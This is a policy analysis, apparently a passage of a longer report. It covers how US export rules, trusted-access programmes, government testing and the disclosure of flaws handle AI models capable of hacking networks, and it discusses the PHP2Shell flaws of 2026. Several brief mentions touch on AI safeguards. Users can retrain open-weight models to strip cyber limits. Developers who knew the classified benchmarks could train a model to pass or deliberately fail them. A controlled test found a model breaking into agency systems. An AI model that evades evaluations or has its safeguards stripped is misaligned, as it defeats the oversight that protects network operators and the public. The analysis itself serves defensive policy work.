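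Better methods can make up for lost chips. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every six months, a developer that lost half its computing power would make up the loss in about four months (6 × ln 2 / ln 3). That rate is a guess based on Nesov's estimate of progress since Fable 5, though Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training also suggests that methods matter a lot. American developers benefit from better methods too, so a Chinese developer may stay behind them. But a hospital with a weak network is in danger once any downloadable model can break in, however far ahead the best closed models are.

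Smaller models also make attacks cheaper. A model with 750 billion parameters takes up 375 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on two B300s. If Z.ai's comparison holds for hacking, attackers who can get the weights could rent a quarter as many chips as they need for Kimi K3.

### Smuggled chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. This would be more than 20 times the number of H100s in the training example, though many companies would share the chips and use many to serve customers.

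The public evidence from analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research company, is a gap in trade figures. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers that companies can legally sell. But servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which the analysts think only AI servers could explain. SemiAnalysis sells its more detailed data, so outsiders can't check the full estimate.

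The five-country licence requirement gives BIS a chance to question large orders before the chips leave. It may also shift smuggling to other countries. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of smuggled chips is middlemen who reexport them from the United States. A sudden rise in orders from a country outside the five, without a matching rise in working data centres, would be a sign that smuggling had shifted there. Inspectors could also check whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

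According to the same analysts, Chinese companies can also get computing power legally by building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad. Congress may deal with this separately, since a rule on chip exports doesn't fit chips that never leave the country.

### Whether slower training is worth the cost

Slowing training abroad is most useful against abilities that are still scarce, such as breaking into well-defended networks. If a chip shortage delays the first open-weight model with such an ability by three months, software makers have three more months to fix flaws. Unlike the June directive, the chip rule doesn't immediately take a model away from the people fixing those flaws.

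The rule may come too late to delay the next important step, an open-weight model able to break into Zero Energy. If the earlier estimate is right, that model will arrive between January and April 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence, seven months after Kimi K3's release. A developer could finish a training run in that time. The rule is more likely to affect models due later in 2027, unless suppliers cut customers off early.

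Some suppliers appear to have done so. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would also affect local buyers with no Chinese customers. Those figures show a quick commercial effect but don't measure how much of the lost computing power Chinese developers would have used for training.

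The rule is also a blunt way to reduce hacking, because it affects any kind of model. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot released a version of Kimi that was better at programming and financial research, and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks. China Daily is state-owned, and a user could retrain an open-weight model to remove such limits. But if the limits work, the chip rule slows developers equally, whether they reduce the danger or ignore it. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has also warned of countermeasures.

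Delaying hacking ability by a few months would be a weak reason to restrict this much legitimate computing. The case for the rule is stronger if a government also wants to slow military and intelligence uses of AI, as BIS does. The government could target the rule better by granting licences more readily to developers that let outside experts test their models before release and that fix the problems those experts find.

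### Checking who rents the chips

Most attackers who rent chips need far less computing power than the November rule's threshold. Eight B200s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 288,000, or 2.4 per cent of that threshold. To cover these attackers, a government would have to require cloud providers to check much smaller rentals.

Checking customers who rent advanced chips would affect fewer people than screening everyone who uses a chatbot, because few people rent eight such chips at once. A provider could ask anyone renting enough memory to run a leading open-weight model for proof of identity and a verified payment method. For larger or longer rentals, it could also ask who owns the customer's company and what the chips are for. A security company that wants to test its clients' networks could show the clients' written permission once and then work without further delay.

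The provider would also have to monitor customers after they sign up. A company that rents out bare chips usually can't read the customer's prompts, but it can see connections leaving its network. A machine that tries thousands of logins at unrelated companies is suspicious whatever model it runs. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also see the prompts, so it can apply the same kinds of filters as a closed model's developer. But more monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and a hospital may rent bare chips specifically to keep its records away from a model provider.

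Identity checks won't stop an attacker who uses somebody else's account. The criminals Google caught running attack agents had taken over a real organisation's cloud systems, so a check on the customer would have found nothing wrong. Providers could limit the damage by asking for confirmation when an account orders advanced chips for the first time, and by giving customers a quick way to shut everything down.

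Attackers can also move to a provider in a country with no such requirement. The United States has some influence there because exporters need its permission to ship most of the best chips. It could make basic customer checks a condition of chip licences, starting with the five countries where exporters now need one. This would not affect chips that are already abroad or smuggled, or states that own their chips. If investigators kept tracing attacks to rented machines whose providers had done every required check, the government would need to tighten monitoring of active accounts, because more checks at sign-up would not help.

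## Keeping defenders supplied under a restriction

A restriction on a hacking model helps only if defenders can use the model while attackers can't. In 2026, AI companies tried to do this through trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The models found flaws much faster than people could fix them, so access was often of little use to defenders who lacked the staff to make repairs.

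### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

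The partners mostly searched their own code. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

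Outsiders can't check most of these figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has patched, but it could still publish how many flaws each partner has fixed.

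On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic began replacing Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for these partners, and three days later the June directive cut them off. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access for some of them, which Anthropic described as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Mayer Brown. The same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were.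 Companies chose their own partners at first, but within three months the government had a say in who got access.

### Checking larger numbers of users

OpenAI admitted far more people. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added higher tiers for users who could show they worked in cyber defence. Individuals verify their own identity, while companies apply for a whole team. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview.

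OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids even approved users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without authorisation. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Anthropic later widened access to Mythos 5 in two ways. The first was to build the model into existing security tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users of these tools receive only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a patch. The model refuses to carry out attacks, and a person has to approve each fix. This suits a hospital that wants its code checked and has no use for a hacking agent. But anyone can download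 popular open-source software and submit it for checking, and a description of an unpatched flaw in that software is valuable to attackers too.

The second was a larger Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards. It reopened on 6 October with three tiers, and existing Glasswing members moved into one called Specialized Access. In November it began offering Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which is awkward for testers whose prompts contain clients' secrets. Some customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing any of their data can keep those agreements until the company can run its automated monitoring on data held in the customers' own systems.

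| Arrangement | Who can get in | Checks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April | Makers and maintainers of critical software | Selection by Anthropic | About 50 organisations |
| Glasswing, June | Also utilities, healthcare and other critical infrastructure | Security requirements before access | About 150 more |
| Mythos 5 exemption, 26 June | Certain partners, including their foreign employees | Approval by the Commerce Department | Unclear |
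| OpenAI's trusted access, April | Individuals and security teams | Identity checks, with more for higher tiers | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Application, then 30-day data retention by default | Unclear |

Every added user is another account an attacker could steal or borrow. If each organisation independently has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 5 per cent for 50 organisations, 18 per cent for 200 and 63 per cent for 1,000. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. At that size, a provider has to assume that attackers hold some approved accounts. It therefore has to limit what any one account can do and watch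 for use against systems the customer doesn't own.

### Whom to admit first

Makers of widely used software have the strongest claim to access, because one fix can protect all their customers. Their staff also know the code and have the right to change it. An electricity company that finds a flaw in a supplier's product can only report it and try to shield the affected machines.

Operators of critical infrastructure have problems that no supplier can solve for them, such as exposed machines, weak settings and software that nobody has updated. They can also use a model to spot attacks in progress, including ones that a software patch would not have prevented. At one bank in Project Glasswing, for example, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account.

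Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used code, often in their spare time. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Better tools for finding flaws will add to these maintainers' backlog unless somebody also pays people to work through it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's later grants are partly meant to fund this work, and that they cover patching live vulnerabilities and building processes that other projects can reuse.

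A rough way to compare candidates is to multiply the number of machines that run their software by the share of flaws they fix and the share of users who install the fix. Suppose a volunteer project runs on 100 million machines and fixes 10 per cent of the serious flaws found, and half of its users install each fix. Each flaw found then protects 5 million machines on average. A company whose product runs on 20 million machines, and which fixes 90 per cent of flaws and gets each fix to 90 per cent of users, protects about 16 million. The company makes better use of a scarce place in the programme, but if money for staff raised the volunteers' share of flaws fixed to 40 per cent, they would protect 20 million machines per flaw.

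The same comparison favours admitting foreign defenders, because software made in one country runs in many others and attackers choose victims across borders. In one campaign that October, a group looked for vulnerable firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A restriction that supplied only American defenders would have left the other three countries without help.

Giving a foreign partner access to the model carries a real risk, because the partner may have to share what it finds with its own government, and American officials can't easily inspect its offices or prosecute its staff. But the provider hosts the model, so it can log the partner's use and close the account. A sensible licence would name the organisation, limit it to testing systems it owns or has permission to test, and cover all its staff on that work whatever their nationality. The existing exemption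 for vulnerability disclosure isn't enough, because it lets a researcher explain a flaw to a foreign software maker but doesn't give that maker access to a model to look for others.

### Defenders who are not on the list

The security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings objected that they came from ordinary defensive questions. Riegler and colleagues add that nobody had an agreed, independent way to score how serious the jailbreak was. A partner list doesn't resolve this objection for the many defenders not on it, such as small software companies or independent researchers.

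The best reply is that a list of approved partners preserves the most valuable uses. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people who will never have access to Mythos. This argument is convincing for shared software, but much less so for the programs that companies write for themselves, because no partner will ever look at that code.

Defenders also repair many flaws with models that anyone can buy. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security, a scanning product then running on the public Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. Anthropic says public models can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. So defenders who lost Fable 5 in June but kept Opus could continue much of their work. An order that also covered Opus would have done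 far more damage.

The reply also depends on when the exemption comes. Commerce exempted partners two weeks after it restricted Mythos 5, and until then the order stopped the most valuable uses along with the rest. Officials could have avoided this by attaching the list of exempted partners to the first letter, since Anthropic had already chosen and vetted them.

### From a finding to an installed fix

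When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model found possible flaws faster than people checked and patched them. By 22 May, it had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

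Each step takes skilled human work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. The number of patches was low partly because many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number was probably higher.

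Little had improved by the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months into the project. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, and fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

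According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, and maintainers had confirmed patches for 97, leaving 1,499 open. About 15 weeks later, the ledger listed 2,096 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed, or about 1,877 if the dashboard's higher count of fixes is right. The backlog had grown by roughly 25 to 40 per cent. On the dashboard's figures, maintainers were fixing about 22 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need about 20 months to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived, whereas the lead time over open-weight models is four to seven months.

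Poor reports use up some of that capacity. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws while the reports are pending, attackers may be finding them too.

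A patch protects users only after they install it. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP underpins about 70 per cent of websites, according to an estimate quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2026, its developers issued emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

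According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, one of the flaws had been on record since an outside audit in 2024. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix because members feared that each option would break existing programs or cause new problems. Few developers knew that part of the code well enough to help, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Work on the fix stopped and restarted for months.

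AI companies reviewed the code in 2026, and the flaws drew serious attention that August. The Hacker News credits researchers at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif, with reporting them. OpenAI says frontier AI found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may well be right, and the discovery gave PHP's developers at least seven weeks to prepare. But the project's problem since 2024 had been delay, rather than the lack of a better way to find flaws. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, called the delay a structural failure and asked companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

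The developers planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October and shared them in advance under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Details leaked on 20 October. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The PHP Foundation also accused the software company Chainguard of breaking it (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

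Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of exploitation justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon has since found that someone tried the exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, so knowledge of the flaws had probably spread before the public leak. Amazon doesn't know how it spread, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Early patches also carry a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what changed.

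PHP released its patches on 21 October at about 14:00 UTC, 12 hours after Amazon saw the first of several trial exploits that day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated. Two days later, PHP warned of another flaw, which affected only unusual configurations, and fixed it in its routine release on 19 November.

The mass attack that many people expected did not come in the following week. By 26 October, one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes by then were 35 break-ins on a decoy that a researcher had made easy to attack. Three days later, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. More than 22.6 million systems on the internet were potentially affected, but attackers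 had not compromised any WordPress site, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026).

One group did much better by choosing its targets. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 23 and 24 October, suspected Chinese hackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), they found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed the list by country and software version to 240, and broke into about one in ten. On most of these they left only a way to return. They went further on two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, probably stealing passwords, keys and a full list of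 its users.

The security company Dream, which uncovered the campaign, found traces of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and an installed copy of Claude Code. Limits on Fable or Mythos would probably not have stopped this group, but faster patching might have, since the group attacked two to three days after PHP released its fixes. Early access to the best model does not guarantee a quick repair. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, patched the Linux flaw in its firewalls only about a month after the attacks (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*).

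*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that by December, people in the industry were debating whether the emergency response had been an overreaction. The exploit was hard to use because attackers had to adapt it to each kind of server, which would have limited the damage anyway. But another security company, Trail of Bits, said it had a private exploit that worked on ordinary servers under normal load. If so, rapid patching may have prevented much worse damage. Website owners could not have known on 21 October how soon attackers would build something similar.

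### Signs that an allocation is failing

Governments and providers can watch for several signs, most of which appeared in 2026:

- **Reported flaws pile up faster than maintainers fix them.** More money should go to checking and repair before the programme admits more people to look for flaws.
- **Maintainers reject or downgrade many reports.** The finders should check more carefully before they send anything.
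- **Other people find the same flaws first.** The queue between discovery and disclosure is too long.
- **Attackers exploit a flaw that defenders already knew about.** Either the repair took too long or the secret leaked, and the cure is different in each case.
- **Patches exist but operators haven't installed them.** The programme is neglecting utilities, hospitals and the makers of equipment that contains other people's software.
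- **Qualified defenders wait weeks for approval, or foreign ones never get it.** The checks cost more than they protect.
- **Approved accounts turn up in attacks.** The checks are too weak, or the provider is watching too little after approval.

A government could monitor most of these by making reporting a condition of the licence. Each month, the provider would give the number of flaws its partners had confirmed, reported and fixed, and the age of the oldest serious flaw still open. Partners would supply the share of their customers who had installed each fix. The provider could break down the totals by type of organisation and country without revealing any flaw. Officials would learn within a month or two whether the delay they had imposed on everyone was leading to repairs.

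## Coordinating government testing and use of offensive AI

Several parts of the US government deal with AI models that can hack, with different aims. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests the models, but it also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks and helps companies protect theirs. The Commerce Department contains CAISI, which tests models, and BIS, which can restrict their export. The National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates policy. President Trump divided much of the work among them in an executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

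### The June order, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a process for testing new models and a voluntary framework for developers.

The tests are classified benchmarks of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the use of the NSA "a significant institutional choice". The order gives no number or public definition for the threshold, so developers will probably have to ask the government whether their models qualify, according to Latham & Watkins'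 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies while it is still in development. If it does, the developer can help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft of the order had asked for up to 90 days before public release, but that companies argued this would slow them down.

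Even 30 days of government testing can reduce the time defenders have to prepare. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so a month is 14 to 25 per cent of that lead. If rival developers are making progress independently, testing uses up time in which trusted partners could be fixing their software. Defenders lose much less if the rivals depend on distillation, because rivals can't start copying the model until they have access to it.

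Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, however, and the Commerce Department relied on export law when it demanded licences for Anthropic's models. The order gives BIS no named role, since Commerce takes part through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The officials who judged a model's danger therefore worked under different rules from those who could restrict it.

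Section 2, on defence, required a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA was in a poor position to do this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not.

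### What officials did with the framework

Companies came under pressure to take part before the framework existed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Two days later, OpenAI released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

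An official said in early August that the framework was final, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that officials told developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese, and their developers probably would not have volunteered. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

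Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

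Although the government refused to release the records, it had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government cites as its only record on the scheme's legal authority. In the other 28, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

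Those messages were sent between 25 June and 17 September, about one every three days. The earliest came five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI's limited release, though the list doesn't name the companies. Officials were therefore approving individual customers before they had finished writing the rules for approvals.

The most recent account, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei doesn't name the models or say what happened to a company that objected. If the report is right, the scheme has sometimes worked like a licensing system, although it disclaims any licensing power.

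### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In May, members of Congress had asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to handle large numbers of AI-discovered flaws (*AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter*, Representative Latta's office, 2026). The clearinghouse in the June order was meant to do much of this. Its staff would stop several groups from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches.

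On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed initiative that coordinates repairs of cybersecurity vulnerabilities but can't order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, CISA and the Treasury added a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate findings, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

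Removing duplicates would help the volunteer maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down, but they would still have to write the patches. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies may also hesitate to contribute. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

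A list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to spies. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, takes part in Gold Eagle, and the June order does not prohibit using a company's report for hacking. A written promise that nobody will do so would give companies a reason to report flaws, and the government would give up little by making it.

### How much needs to be secret

The government says that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it can't safely release even parts of them. Secrecy has benefits. If developers knew the benchmark questions, they could train a model to pass or deliberately fail them. Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose whose accounts to steal. The government also says it derived the partner names from confidential customer lists, which companies might stop supplying if it published the names.

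These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. A developer can't cheat on a test by reading how to submit a model, how long officials have to reply or who makes the decision. The UK's AISI publishes the results of its cyber range tests without revealing the solutions. CAISI had also published test findings, but the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites June reports that officials had told CAISI to stop. CAISI still published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

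The secrecy also affects people who aren't involved in the tests. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. A hospital can't find out how to become a trusted partner. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's audit office a role.

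In October, the Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposed two changes that would leave the benchmarks classified. First, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Second, the standards institute NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

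Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would let a rejected hospital see what it lacked. Outside assessors would catch technical mistakes but cause some delay. They would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department already employs them and would choose them. Their findings would have more influence if they also went to Congress.

### An agency that tests models and hacks with them

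The NSA is well qualified to test offensive AI. Its staff break into networks for a living, so they are better at judging whether a model can do it, and they can run tests on classified systems that outside laboratories may not touch. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. Chomsky writes in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the NSA's director reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's systems within hours during a controlled test. The account is second-hand and gives few details.

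But the NSA also wants to use those models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and planned to use it, according to Defense One. Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the agency was testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and testing its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026).

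The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), he promised to keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles". The two organisations already work together on AI. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a task force that is led by a Cyber Command officer and gets most of its technical expertise from the NSA's AI Security Center.

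An agency that both tests hacking models and uses them has a conflict of interest. It may be tempted to recommend a longer delay before others get a model it wants to keep to itself, to set the threshold for testing low so that it sees more models early, or to keep quiet about a flaw it finds while testing. A company that depends on the agency's approval may find it hard to refuse a request for a version with fewer safeguards. None of this requires bad faith, because an officer who has seen a model produce valuable intelligence may overrate the danger of letting anyone else have it.

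The encryption episode of 2026 gives some evidence that the NSA also cares about protecting communications. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly for fear that China would steal it. The NSA then publicly urged organisations to change their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. If the NSA cared only about reading other people's messages, it would have had reason to stay silent. But the discussions had gone on since the summer, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay protected users and how much protected the NSA's own methods.

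Splitting up the work would reduce the conflict. The NSA could write and run the classified tests, while an official with no hacking mission decided how to act on the results. Britain comes closer to this arrangement because AISI belongs to the science department, while the NCSC, which advises on cyber defence, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In the United States, the decision could go to the National Cyber Director or the Commerce Department, and the NSA's advice could be recorded so that Congress could see when officials overruled it.

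### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

An agency that uses an AI model to find a software flaw can tell the software's maker or use the flaw for its own hacking. The NSA reportedly used an exploit called EternalBlue against Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until somebody stole it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, after the agency warned it about the flaw, but many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers.

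American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. The public charter dates from November 2017. It works as follows:

1. An agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The NSA, which acts as secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
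3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense and the CIA. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
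5. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should normally hear within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board can also choose a middle course, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some users how to protect themselves without revealing it.

Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos 5 to examine a file-transfer program and finds a flaw that lets an attacker run code without logging in. The program runs at 40,000 organisations, including American hospitals and a foreign defence ministry that the NSA wants to spy on. The NSA recommends keeping the flaw secret, and Homeland Security objects. The charter's criteria would apply roughly as follows.

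| What the board considers | Facts in this case | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| How widely people use the product | 40,000 organisations, including hospitals | Disclosure |
| What an attacker needs | Only a network connection | Disclosure |
| Whether others will find the flaw | Likely, if they have a similar model | Disclosure |
| Whether users will install a patch | Hospitals are slow, and attackers can study the patch | Keeping, weakly |
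| Intelligence value | A way into the ministry | Keeping |
| Other ways to get the intelligence | A human source with partial access | Disclosure, weakly |
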